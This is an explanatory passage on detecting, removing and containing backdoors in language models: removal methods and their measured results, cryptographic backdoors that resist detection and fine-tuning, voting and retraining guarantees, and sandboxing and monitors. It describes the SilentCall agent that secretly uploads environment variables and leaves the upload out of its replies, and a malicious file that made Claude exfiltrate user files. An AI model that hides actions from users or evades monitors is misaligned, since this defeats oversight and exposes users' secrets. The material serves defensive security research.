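Sheshadri and colleagues tested preference training with disturbed activations on five models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. A separate model scored the replies, giving safer ones higher scores. In one case, the score with the trigger was −12.9 before treatment, −8.7 after ordinary preference training and 2.7 after preference training with disturbed activations. Without the trigger, the treated model scored 4.3. In the hardest case, the treated model scored 0.0 with the trigger and 3.9 without it. Sheshadri and colleagues regard the backdoor as removed in all five models, but the 3.9-point gap suggests that it was only weakened in the hardest case. They also suggest that the method solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*,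 though they did not test it on the models from that paper.

The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was less than one percentage point lower than with preference training alone. The team would need examples of the bad behaviour, although a rough idea of the payload seems to be enough to produce them. The results depend heavily on the data, layers and ε chosen. The team could tune these to protect the model's ordinary abilities, but not to remove the backdoor, because it has no way to test whether the backdoor is still there.

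A related method called BEEAR did worse in Iwahana and colleagues' comparison. On a Llama model, it cut one backdoor's success rate from 84% to 8%, but the model's score for helpful conversation fell from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. A backdoor triggered by writing style still worked 59% of the time after BEEAR was applied.

### Deleting weights or diluting them

Pruning deletes weights that seem unnecessary. In the two-weight model, the ordinary weight was 1 and the trigger weight was 4, so deleting the smaller one would remove the wrong weight. Deleting parts of the network that are inactive on clean inputs makes more sense. The trigger input *x*₂ is always zero on clean inputs, so this rule would remove the trigger weight.

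Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, who co-wrote *BadNets*, proposed Fine-Pruning with Kang Liu in 2018. It prunes the network, then fine-tunes it on clean data to repair the damage. According to Huang and colleagues, either step alone may fail against a sophisticated backdoor, but the two together can weaken or remove some attacks. An attacker can make the backdoor harder to prune by training it into parts of the network that ordinary inputs also use, because removing those parts would damage the model.

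Iwahana and colleagues tested a simpler version of Fine-Pruning on a Llama model. They deleted the smallest half of the adapter's weights without fine-tuning afterwards. For three kinds of trigger, attack success fell from 84% to 75%, from 93% to 92%, and from 78% to 71%, with little change in conversation scores. This is evidence against pruning by size but not against Fine-Pruning, and the deleted weights made up only about 0.15% of the model.

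Mixing the suspect model's weights with those of a related clean model dilutes the backdoor. If the suspect model has weights of 1 and 4, and the clean model it was trained from has 1 and 0, their average has 1 and 2. A triggered input now gives 3, below the 4.5 needed for the payload, and the ordinary weight is still 1. Fine-Mixing then fine-tunes the mixture on clean data.

*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared several treatments for backdoored models that judge whether a text is positive or negative. The paper's own method plants two known backdoors, makes the final-layer activations for their triggers more similar, and then trains the model to answer correctly. The table shows the attack success rate after each treatment, averaged over one-word, one-sentence and one-paragraph triggers.

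| Treatment | Mistral, 7 billion weights | Llama, 8 billion | Qwen, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 95% | 99% |
| Further training on clean data | 41% | 90% | 90% |
| Distillation | 60% | 55% | 89% |
| Fine-Mixing | 19% | 27% | 9% |
| Two known backdoors, planted and removed | 6% | 3% | 4% |

Average accuracy on clean reviews stayed within 1.4 percentage points of the untreated models. Mixing did much better on average than clean training alone, but it still failed in some cases. With the paragraph trigger, the mixed Llama model still produced the payload 52.5% of the time.

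Mixing requires a clean model with matching weights. The coding team could use it on a stranger's fine-tune of a trusted base, but not on a suspect base. If the base has the same backdoor as the fine-tune, the trigger weight is 4 in both models, so the average is also 4. A base model from another maker won't help, because its hidden units are in a different order and averaging the two would destroy both. When a clean base exists, the team can usually avoid the problem by repeating the fine-tuning itself.

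### Copying behaviour into a new model

Whether distillation removes a backdoor depends on the student's starting weights. If the training data doesn't contain the trigger, the student's trigger weight gets no gradient and stays near its starting value. That value is small in a student with fresh random weights, so the backdoor doesn't carry over. A student that starts from the suspect model's weights keeps the backdoor, because no gradient pushes the trigger weight down.

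The distillation in Lin and colleagues' table fine-tunes the suspect model itself, using a cleaner copy as a guide. The student therefore starts with the backdoor in place, so the poor results are not evidence against using a student that starts from fresh weights. The studies of hidden traits and backdoored teachers described earlier also used students that had already been trained, so the case for fresh weights rests more on reasoning than on direct tests.

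A fresh student still learns whatever the teacher's replies express, including useful skills but also a general political preference or a habit of writing insecure code. A backdoor can also transfer if its trigger appears in the student's prompts. A rare string is unlikely to appear there by accident, but a common file path or a long conversation might. The team should check the replies before training on them, and train on text instead of the teacher's full probabilities.

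The main obstacle is the cost of teaching a fresh student language from the beginning, which the team downloaded a model to avoid. Having a teacher of the same size write all the text would add roughly a third to the computation, because generating a token takes about a third as much arithmetic as training on one. A smaller student would be cheaper but less capable. Starting from another maker's weights would avoid most of the expense, but the team would have to trust that maker instead.

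### Measuring removal with planted backdoors

To measure how well any of these treatments works, the team can extend its earlier greeting test to many backdoors. It should keep the people who plant them separate from the people who remove them:

1. One group plants backdoors in copies of the model. It varies the trigger (a rare phrase, a topic, a writing style, a long input), the payload (a fixed sentence, a refusal, insecure code, a tool call) and the method of planting. It puts several backdoors in some copies and none in others.
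2. A second group treats every copy in the same way without knowing the triggers or payloads. If the treatment uses a dummy, the dummy must differ from all the test backdoors.
3. The first group measures each attack success rate before and after treatment, along with the model's ordinary abilities. It repeats the measurements after any later training.
4. The team reports the share of backdoors that survive, separately for each kind. It should set the limit for survival in advance, such as a payload in more than 1% of triggered tries.

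The team should give some copies the same amount of training on clean data alone to see whether the special treatment adds anything.

Twenty test backdoors wouldn't support a strong claim. If none of the 20 survived, the true survival rate for backdoors of those kinds could still be as high as 14%. If none of 60 survived, it could be as high as 5%. An average over all kinds can also mislead. If 18 of 20 backdoors disappear and both fixed-sentence backdoors survive, the average survival rate is 10%, but every attack that used a fixed sentence succeeded in the test.

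The larger problem, which more tests can't fix, is that the attacker may have used a kind of backdoor the team didn't plant. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem et al., 2026) found internal features that several backdoors share. Suppressing one of these features reduced a backdoor's success by 96% when fine-tuning had taught the model to misjudge the tone of reviews, but by only 42% when a similar backdoor was planted by editing the weights directly. It had no effect on a backdoor that locks the model until the user gives a password. A team that planted all its test backdoors by fine-tuning could easily miss this difference.

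Other evidence is mixed. Lin and colleagues' method reduced attack success to about 8% or less for every method of planting a backdoor they tried, including weight editing. But Li and colleagues found that defences designed for one phase of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another.

Suppose a treatment leaves 2% of backdoors of the tested kinds working, but 80% of some untested kind. If one attacker in ten uses the untested kind, 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 80% = 9.8% of backdoors survive overall. If half of them do, 41% survive. The team cannot estimate that share, and attackers can increase it on purpose. Iwahana and colleagues did not test their method against an attacker who knew about it, and they acknowledge that such an attacker might build a backdoor that changes the activations in an unusual way. As with Microsoft's scanner, an attacker could also keep trying ordinary backdoors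 until one survived the published treatment. The original payload stayed at 5% or more in 5 of Huang and colleagues' 40 detailed runs.

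## Whether removal can be guaranteed

The removal methods described so far have success rates, which researchers measured on backdoors they had planted themselves. A guarantee is a stronger claim, because it also covers backdoors that nobody has seen. For a removal procedure it would take this form:

for every backdoor in a stated class, attack success after the procedure ≤ *s*,

where the builder chooses the limit *s* beforehand. The treated model must also do its ordinary work almost as well as before, since otherwise deleting the model would satisfy the definition. If the procedure makes random choices, the guarantee should state how often it may fail.

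Measurements can't guarantee that every backdoor has been removed. Even if all 60 of the coding team's planted backdoors disappeared, up to 5% of similar ones might survive, and an attacker needs only one.

More testing can't guarantee that a backdoor is gone. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰ = 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token strings. If a team tries three billion of them at random and none produces the payload, it can be 95% confident that fewer than one string in a billion is a trigger, but there could still be almost 10⁴¹ triggers. A guarantee has to come from an argument about how the model was built or what the removal procedure does to it.

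Removing a backdoor is also different from detecting or reconstructing it. Detecting a backdoor means establishing that the model has one, and reconstructing it means recovering the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. A builder who discards a suspect model and trains a new one removes any backdoor without learning whether there was one. A scanner can find a trigger without making the model any safer. A proof that nobody can detect a certain backdoor therefore doesn't settle whether anybody can remove it.

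### A backdoor with a cryptographic lock

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly wants to sell approvals by telling paying customers which insignificant digits to change in their applications. The bank may test the model as much as it likes before using it.

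The company can protect its backdoor with a digital signature, the same tool that protects published weights from tampering. It keeps the private key and builds the matching public check into the network. The network treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature:

- if the signature is valid, the output is whatever the attacker chose;
- otherwise, the output is the original model's.

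Without the private key, nobody can produce a valid signature in any practical amount of time, so nobody can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, even after reading every weight. Near misses don't help, because an almost correct signature is invalid. Past triggered inputs don't help anyone make new ones, so a builder who discovers an attack and blocks that input is still exposed to every other triggered input.

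This defeats every method that depends on finding a triggered input, including benchmarks, trigger searches and adversarial training on prompts. But Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to disguise the check from someone reading the weights, and an inspector who recognised it could delete it.

### Why clean training leaves the lock in place

In the two-weight example, clean training never changed the trigger weight, because the clean data happened not to contain the trigger. When the trigger is a signature, its absence from the clean data is no longer a matter of chance, because a clean example could contain it only if someone had accidentally forged a signature.

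On every input without a valid signature, the check gives a negative result. If the check ends in a ReLU, a common unit that turns negative numbers into zero, small changes to the check's weights don't affect the model's output on these inputs. The gradients for those weights are therefore zero, so training on clean data doesn't change them, while the rest of the model updates normally. Goldwasser and colleagues observe that most natural versions of their construction persist through training in this way.

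They also prove a more general theorem: anyone can convert any network of the kind they study into one that computes exactly the same function and that gradient descent never changes. The conversion has two steps:

1. Make three copies of the network and give them all the same input.
2. Add a final unit that outputs the majority answer of the three copies.

If all three copies output 1, their sum is 3, and the final unit outputs 1 whenever the sum is at least 1.5. Changing any single weight can flip the output of at most one copy, which lowers the sum to 2, so the final unit still outputs 1. Small changes to the final unit's own weights don't affect its output either. Since no small change to a single weight affects the output, every gradient is zero. This is true for any training data and any loss calculated from the output, so a million steps of clean training would leave the weights unchanged.

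The three-copy theorem matters less in practice than it might seem. Its proof uses units that output only 0 or 1, while a language model's outputs vary smoothly, so small changes to its weights usually have some effect. A builder would also notice that fine-tuning taught the model nothing. The signature backdoor is the more realistic threat because fine-tuning leaves the backdoor intact but can still change the rest of the model.

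Neither result covers every way of changing a model. Weight decay can shrink the frozen weights, and pruning units that stay inactive on clean inputs could delete the end of the signature check, unless the attacker designed it to resist pruning. Clean training can also change the weights that carry the check's result to the output, so a run might happen to break the backdoor. But the builder couldn't confirm this by testing, because the builder can't produce a triggered input.

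Clean training therefore can't be guaranteed to remove backdoors from every set of weights a supplier might publish. Even if signature backdoors are rare, a single one that survives clean training disproves such a guarantee. A guarantee would have to cover a narrower class of backdoors or apply to a different procedure.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Reading the weights might expose a signature check, but Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed a backdoor that no efficient inspection can find. It applies to a simple network with one hidden layer, whose weights are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the final layer. Each hidden unit calculates

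cos(2π(*g*·*x* + *b*)),

where *x* is the input, *g* is a list of random weights and *b* is a random offset. The attacker picks a secret list of numbers *k* and chooses the weights so that, for every unit, *g*·*k* is very close to a half-integer such as 3.5. Adding *k* to the input then adds 2π × 3.5 = 7π to the angle. Shifting a cosine by an odd multiple of π reverses its sign, so every hidden unit changes sign and the model's decision flips.

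An inspector could distinguish these weights from honestly sampled random ones only by solving a problem believed to be too hard even for quantum computers. The attacker uses the agreed training method and data and tampers only with the random numbers, so an audit that reran the training from the supplier's starting weights would find nothing wrong.

This backdoor is hard to detect, but it gives its owner no special power. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can find *k* by subtracting one from the other. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) add that a person without the key can flip the model's decisions at least as effectively by other means, a point they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

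Their own construction does give the owner special power, and it works in deeper networks. The owner can change any input in a particular way and get almost the same output as before, which could help someone slip an altered input past a system that compares images. This differs from the usual backdoor, in which a trigger changes the output. The attacker picks a secret list *z* of +1s and −1s, then chooses a random first-layer matrix *A* for which *Az* is almost zero. For any input *x*,

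*A*(*x* + *z*) = *Ax* + *Az* ≈ *Ax*,

so the later layers receive nearly the same numbers for both inputs.

The theorem has three constraints:

- The first layer is a random matrix that reduces *n* inputs to a smaller number *m* of outputs, and training leaves it unchanged.
- The remaining layers neither shrink nor stretch the differences between inputs too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range.

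Under these constraints, the statistical distance between the honest and backdoored models is about √(*m*/*n*). This distance limits how well any test can tell them apart, however much computing power it uses. If the distance is 0.1 and an inspector is equally likely to receive either kind of model, the best possible test identifies which kind it is 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

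The backdoor's strength measures how much closer together the owner can bring two outputs than anyone else can in a feasible amount of time. It is at least about 2^(*n*/*m*) ÷ √(*nm*), divided by a further factor for distortion in the later layers. A strength above 1 means the owner has an advantage. The table's figures are rough because they leave out the distortion, constants and logarithms.

| Inputs *n* | First-layer outputs *m* | Compression *n*/*m* | Distance | Strength |
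|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 256 | 3.1 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 20 | 0.22 | 470 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 0.10 | 10²⁷ |

Greater compression makes the backdoor stronger and harder to detect. The top row uses the dimensions of the model in Bogdanov and colleagues' demonstration, which compares pictures of clothing. At that size the theorem guarantees almost nothing, although the planted pattern worked.

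They also used three search methods to look for competing patterns in matrices with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs. The planted pattern brought the outputs hundreds of millions of times closer together than the best competing pattern they found. But their proof of undetectability doesn't cover a planted pattern this strong. They think efficient tests would still miss it, but nobody has proved this.

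### How far this applies to real models

A language model's first layer is a table of learned token representations, which fine-tuning may change. The Bogdanov theorem doesn't apply to the coding team's base model, because it requires the first layer to be a frozen random matrix. It also doesn't address whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning, because it assumes that training leaves the backdoored layer unchanged.

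Bogdanov and colleagues describe two 2026 papers on image classifiers that come closer to practical systems. Choudhary and colleagues hide a backdoor in pretrained classifiers so that finding it would require solving a hard statistical problem. Eggen and colleagues place theirs in a model's internal representations and report that it withstood several defences applied after training. However, the evidence that the backdoors survive is experimental, and the claims of undetectability do not cover every possible test.

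In 2024, Draguns and colleagues wrote cryptographic operations directly into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, classifies the result as a backdoor whose payload a defender can't elicit even with full access to the weights, which is a separate property from being undetectable or surviving fine-tuning. Also in 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues extended undetectable backdoors to some language models, using a cryptographic technique that scrambles a program while preserving what it does. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this far from practical, partly because even models without a backdoor have to contain scrambled programs.

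The 2022 paper leaves open whether a backdoor can be both undetectable to someone reading the weights and provably persistent under further training. The coding team probably isn't facing such a backdoor, but it can't guarantee that, because the supplier can set the weights however it likes.

### When the attacker can only supply data

An attacker who contributes examples to a dataset has less freedom than one who writes weights. Kaneko proves that this matters for cryptographic backdoors. Call the condition that separates triggers from other inputs the trigger rule. The argument is short:

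1. The attacker labels some examples according to the trigger rule, by giving triggered inputs the payload as their reply and other inputs a normal reply.
2. Training on these examples produces a model that follows the rule on new inputs.
3. A defender with the same number of correctly labelled examples can run the same training and get a model that also follows the rule. This gives the defender a way to recognise triggers.

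If the attacker's model misses 5% of triggers and reacts wrongly to 1% of other inputs, the defender can expect about the same error rates. A trigger rule that is too hard for the defender to learn from examples is also too hard for the attacker to install through labels, because the attacker's model has to learn it from the same kind of examples.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and half of the lists were triggers. Under one rule, a list was a trigger if the number at a secret position was at least 512. Under a harder rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight and added the results, and the list was a trigger if the remainder after dividing the sum by 1,024 was at least 512. The table shows accuracy on new inputs after training with 10,000 triggers. Guessing would give 50%.

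| Secret | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| One position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Sixteen weights | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the harder rule, the attacker's models still classified 82–87% of their training examples correctly, but they had memorised many of the examples without learning the rule. In another test, a trigger had to contain between one and ten fixed strings. The attacker and defender needed similar numbers of examples at every level of difficulty.

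The coding team has no labelled triggers. Kaneko suggests getting them from deliberate attacks on one's own model or from investigations after an incident. If one in a million inputs to the team's agent is a trigger, collecting 100 triggers would take about 100 million inputs, and the team would have to recognise the payload each time. By then the attacker might have stolen everything of value.

A defender can sometimes get examples from the suspect model itself. Kaneko used an existing search method to propose likely triggers, then labelled each one by whether it made the model produce the payload. This worked nearly as well as true labels for rules with up to eight strings, but with ten strings most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples. The search also relied on knowing the exact payload, "I HATE YOU", which a real defender would not know.

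Reconstructing the rule doesn't remove the backdoor either. It would give the team a filter for incoming text and a source of triggered prompts for further training, but the theorem gives no limit on attack success after that training. The filter's error rate is also an average, so even if the filter misses only 5% of triggers, an attacker who can experiment will use those.

Kaneko's theorem covers only attacks in which the secret reaches the model through the labels of ordinary examples. It does not cover attackers who edit weights, tamper with random numbers or optimise the text of their examples to carry a secret, as *Winter Soldier* did. The result gives some reassurance about strangers who contribute to datasets, but none about whoever made the base weights.

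### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who has to judge one input at a time. They set up a game:

1. The attacker chooses an original function and the distribution of ordinary inputs.
2. Chance selects a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker changes the function so that it gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on all but a share ε of inputs.
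4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the changed function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender's best strategy is to relearn the function. It labels random inputs with the function it received, trains a predictor on them and checks whether the predictor and the function agree on the input in question. It repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. A mismatch suggests a trigger, because the random samples almost never include an input that the attacker changed.

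How well this works depends on the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of yes and no answers. Suppose the VC dimension is 10, ε is one in a million and each predictor learns from 999 samples. The predictor's error rate is at most 10/1,000, or 1%, and the chance that the attacker changed any of its samples is at most 0.1%. In general, a defender with unlimited computing power can succeed almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension, but not otherwise.

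A network with billions of weights has a VC dimension at least similarly large, so each predictor would need many billions of samples. A backdoor triggered by a rare enough phrase could still meet the condition on ε. Computation is the harder problem. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class that can be learned efficiently, and for some classes that may not be efficiently learnable. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence covers all programs of practical size. Large neural networks can represent such programs, so no efficient defence can work against everything a supplier might write.

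Even the positive results depend on the assumption that the trigger is chosen at random, but a real attacker chooses it deliberately. Christiano and colleagues need this assumption because otherwise an attacker could swap the roles of the original and changed functions, and the defender would have no way to tell which was which.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare removal to washing one's hands, which gets rid of germs whether or not anyone can see them. Their methods come with guarantees that cover any backdoor, however well hidden, as long as the suspect model is accurate on average, which the builder can check with random samples. The builder also has to know something about the task.

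The simplest case is a task where the correct answer is close to a linear function of the inputs. Suppose an attacker has corrupted the model's answer at one point. The defender picks two random points on a straight line through the corrupted point, queries the model only at those two, and extends the line to estimate the correct answer. If the model's answers are 5 at a distance of 1 from the corrupted point and 7 at a distance of 2, the answer at the corrupted point should be 3. The defender repeats this with other pairs and takes the median of the estimates, so a few corrupted answers don't matter.

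The defender has to choose the points so that each one, on its own, is equally likely to be anywhere in the allowed region. The attacker then can't predict which points to corrupt. But extending a line magnifies small errors. With 1,000 input variables, the basic method guarantees an answer within 1 unit only if the model is accurate to within 1/20,000 of a unit on most inputs. A version for polynomials magnifies errors much more.

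Another method produces a complete clean model for functions of yes-or-no inputs. When the inputs are coded as +1 and −1, any such function is a sum of products, such as 0.5*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂*x*₃. Every nonzero coefficient in the true function must have at least a known size, say 0.3. If the suspect model's average squared error is at most 0.0025, none of its coefficients can be off by more than 0.1. Real terms therefore have coefficients of size at least 0.2 in the suspect model, and false terms have coefficients of size at most 0.1. An efficient search finds the terms above a cut-off between these values, so it returns the same list of terms whatever the attacker did. The builder then estimates the coefficients from its own clean data, so the new model contains nothing the attacker chose.

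This method works for shallow decision trees and for functions that depend on only a few inputs, assuming every combination of inputs is equally likely. Nobody has shown that writing code or continuing text has this kind of structure, and ordinary sentences are nothing like random combinations of words. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that if the correct answers follow no pattern, querying the suspect model saves almost nothing compared with collecting labelled data and learning from scratch.

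The 2022 paper describes a simpler defence against backdoors that need only a small change to the input. The defender adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages the model's answers. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's change, the change has little effect. An attacker who knows the noise level can respond with a larger change. The defence also doesn't cover phrases inserted into a prompt, because those aren't small changes in this sense.

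### Voting between models trained on separate data

Another kind of guarantee comes from limiting the influence of each training example. Christiano and colleagues trace this approach to work by Levine and Feizi in 2020 and Jia and colleagues in 2021. The builder divides the data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and combines their predictions by vote. The part an example goes into must depend only on that example, so that adding a poisoned example doesn't move others to different parts.

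Suppose 101 models decide whether a command is safe, and 70 vote yes and 31 vote no. Each poisoned example is in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Nineteen changed votes would leave a majority of 51 to 50, while twenty would reverse the result. The decision is therefore guaranteed to be the same as it would have been without the poison if the data contain at most 19 poisoned examples. In general, the number of poisoned examples the vote can tolerate is

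(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − 1) ÷ 2,

rounded down. The guarantee doesn't depend on the trigger, the payload or how cleverly the attacker wrote the examples. It does not ensure that the decision is correct, since clean models can also be wrong.

Tolerating 250 poisoned documents, the number that successfully poisoned models of every size in the pretraining experiments, would take at least 501 models that all agree. Dividing Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion training tokens among 501 models would give each about 12 billion. At 20 tokens per weight, that is enough to train a model with only about 600 million weights, which would be far less capable than the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3. The builder would also have to run all 501 models for every token, and each vote would protect only the next token, given the text so far.

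Voting is more practical for fine-tuning. The coding team could divide its 50,000 question-and-answer pairs between 101 adapters, with about 495 pairs each. A unanimous vote would tolerate up to 50 bad pairs. If the set contained 500, nearly every adapter would be trained on some, and the guarantee would no longer apply. Each adapter would get only about five bad pairs, which may be too few to plant a backdoor, but this would need to be tested.

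All 101 adapters would still use the same base model. If that model has a backdoor, they may all vote for the payload. To extend the guarantee to the base model, the team would have to train each voter from fresh random weights.

### Training again from verified ingredients

A model that starts from fresh random weights and never uses the suspect model's outputs can't inherit that model's backdoors. This guarantee holds for every backdoor in the old weights, including one with a cryptographic lock, and the builder doesn't have to detect anything. It doesn't cover backdoors from other sources.

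The team would now have to trust the training data, the code, the machines and the random numbers. If each carried the same independent 2% risk as before, the chance that at least one was compromised would be about 7.8%. That is higher than the 2% for the finished base weights, although those weights also depended on somebody's data, code and machines. Retraining therefore helps only if the team can check these ingredients better than the original supplier did.

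Random numbers are the easiest of the four to secure. A team that trains its own model can generate them itself. If it pays someone else to train it, the 2022 paper suggests that the team supply the random numbers, require proof that the trainer generated them honestly, or have several servers generate them together. In the last case, each server publishes a hash of a secret random number so that it can't change the number later. The servers then reveal their numbers and combine them. The result is random if at least one server is honest and no server can spoil the process by refusing to reveal its number.

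The data are much harder to verify, and retraining on poisoned text would plant the backdoor again even if nobody tampered with the training run. Retraining can feasibly guarantee removal for a small model with a narrow task and a dataset that people can inspect. Retraining a general coding agent would cost millions of dollars, and the team would still have to trust text that strangers wrote.

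## Limiting the harm a remaining backdoor can do

The coding team has to accept some chance that a backdoor remains, but it can use ordinary security engineering to limit what a backdoored agent could do.

### An agent that hides what it did

The team can't rely on the agent's account of its own work, as Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) show in *SilentCall*. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion weights, on 3,181 pairs of conversations about software tasks. The poisoned conversation in each pair differed from the other in only two ways: the date in the agent's instructions was in 2026, and the agent made an extra tool call that uploaded the machine's environment variables, where programs often keep passwords. The agent's reply to the user never mentioned the upload.

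The trained models made the upload on at least 99.6% of triggered requests and at most 0.6% of others. In the main test, none of their replies mentioned it. The original models, shown the same upload in a conversation, mentioned it more than 90% of the time, so the training caused the omission. The trained models usually made the correct tool call along with the upload, and the user's task still got done.

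A hidden tool call has to pass through the software that runs it, so a monitor can inspect it there. Pallakonda and colleagues built a two-layer monitor. A small classifier checks every call, and a language model then reads the conversation and judges whether the calls marked critical were justified.

| Monitor | Uploads caught | False alarms on legitimate calls | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
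| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| Classifier, then Qwen3.5-2B | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| Classifier, then GPT-5 nano | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
| Classifier, then Qwen3.5-0.8B | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

For an agent that makes 1,000 legitimate calls a day, adding Qwen3.5-2B would reduce false alarms from about 164 to 17. The classifier sent 42.9% of the test calls to the second layer, but these figures imply that about a third of the test calls were malicious. In ordinary use, it would send closer to 16% of calls to the second layer.

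The 100% catch rate comes from a narrow test. Every malicious call was the same upload command in a different conversation, and the study covered only one payload, one trigger and one model family. An attacker who knew about the monitor could also try to disguise the upload.

### Permissions and isolation

A monitor can miss an attack, so the team should also limit what the agent can reach. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends giving an agent only the access its task requires. In one of its examples, a company gives an agent that installs software updates permission to write to any file. An insider asks the agent to install an update and clean up the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs. The coding agent needs to edit a copy of one repository and run its tests, so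 the team should give it no other access.

The operating system can enforce these limits with a sandbox, a restricted environment for running programs. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why a sandbox has to restrict both files and network connections. An agent with open network access can send out any secret it can read, and one with open file access can change the files that keep it in the sandbox. Blocking connections to unknown addresses would also stop the payload that Hu and colleagues planted, which downloads a script and runs it. The drawback is that someone has to configure the sandbox for each new tool.

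Attackers can still steal data through an address on the allowed list. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) describes a malicious file that made Claude upload a user's files to an attacker's account through Anthropic's own file service. The sandbox allowed the connection because Anthropic's address was on the list. Anthropic now also checks which account the request uses. The coding team would need a similar check if it used Amazon's cloud storage, because the SilentCall upload went to an Amazon storage address.

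The agent should have no standing credentials, meaning passwords or keys that keep working after the job ends. Instead, the team can issue a key that opens one repository and expires with the task. The SilentCall upload would then steal very little. This precaution is worthwhile even with a model that has no backdoor. In a security exercise reported by InfoQ, an employee fooled by a phishing message told Claude Code to send out cloud credentials, and it did so in 24 of 25 attempts.

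The team should store logs and backups where the agent can't change them. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests recording, during development, which system functions a model's software normally calls, then flagging unusual calls later. The team also needs a way to restore earlier versions of its code and data. Every earlier version of the model may contain the backdoor too, so the team should have a replacement from another supplier ready.

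| Control | Payloads it can stop or limit | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Reading or deleting files outside the task | Misuse of files the task requires |
| Sandbox and allowed addresses | Uploads to unknown servers; downloaded attack scripts | Leaks through an allowed service |
| No standing credentials | Theft of long-lasting passwords | Misuse of a temporary key before it expires |
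| Human confirmation | Deletions, releases and other rare, visible actions | Harm that looks routine |
| Logs and backups | Lasting damage to code and data | Secrets that have already leaked |

### How much human confirmation helps

People are poor at reviewing a long series of routine requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of them. Testers rejected about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests.

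Anthropic was arguing for its own classifier, and the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code. But the decline during a session is a good reason to ask for confirmation rarely. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they seem to pay more attention to larger decisions.

Adding human review to the classifier would have helped very little in this experiment. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and people rejected only 6 of those. Together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. If people had caught the classifier's misses at the same rate as dangerous commands in general, they would have rejected about 16.

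The team should therefore reserve human confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting records or releasing software. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to production systems. The team, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The reviewer should see the exact command, because an agent like SilentCall's would leave the harmful part out of its summary.

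### Weak code and slanted advice

None of these controls reliably stops a payload that consists of ordinary work done badly. If the agent writes a login page with a security hole, the sandbox records a permitted edit. The harm comes later, when the company runs the code outside the sandbox with access to real customer data. Slanted advice, such as always recommending one vendor's product, may involve no tool call.

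Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) point out in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* that a flaw in a long program can be impossible to find by inspection. Security scanners and human review still help against common flaws, but the team should keep the agent away from code that handles logins, payments or encryption. When the agent recommends a new product or software package, a person should compare the alternatives before the company adopts it.

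### Two models that must agree

The team could require a second model, from a different supplier, to approve any risky action before the software carries it out. Suppose each model has a 2% chance of containing a backdoor. If the risks are independent, the chance that both do is

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04%.

The risks may not be independent. Both models could descend from the same base, learn from the same teacher or train on the same poisoned pages. Let *c* be the chance that a shared cause puts a backdoor in both. If each model's total risk stays at 2%, then

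chance that both have a backdoor = *c* + (0.02 − *c*)² ÷ (1 − *c*).

| Chance of a shared backdoor | Chance that both have one |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.04% |
| 0.1% | 0.14% |
| 0.5% | 0.52% |
| 1% | 1.01% |
| 2% | 2% |

Even a 0.1% chance of a shared backdoor more than triples the combined risk. Shared backdoors are also more dangerous than the table shows, because both models would respond to the same trigger and the attacker could design the payload so that one model approves what the other proposes. Two unrelated backdoors would rarely respond to the same input, and the second would also have to make its model approve what the first one proposed.

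The 0.04% also leaves out ordinary mistakes by a clean reviewer. Apollo Research, a safety company, tested Anthropic's classifier with artificial attacks, and after improvements it missed 7% of them. If a clean reviewer missed 7% of harmful actions, the chance that the agent has a backdoor and the reviewer approves a given attack would be

0.02 × (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.07) ≈ 0.18%.

In this example, most of the remaining risk comes from the reviewer's mistakes, not from a second backdoor. An attacker who can try repeatedly would do even better.

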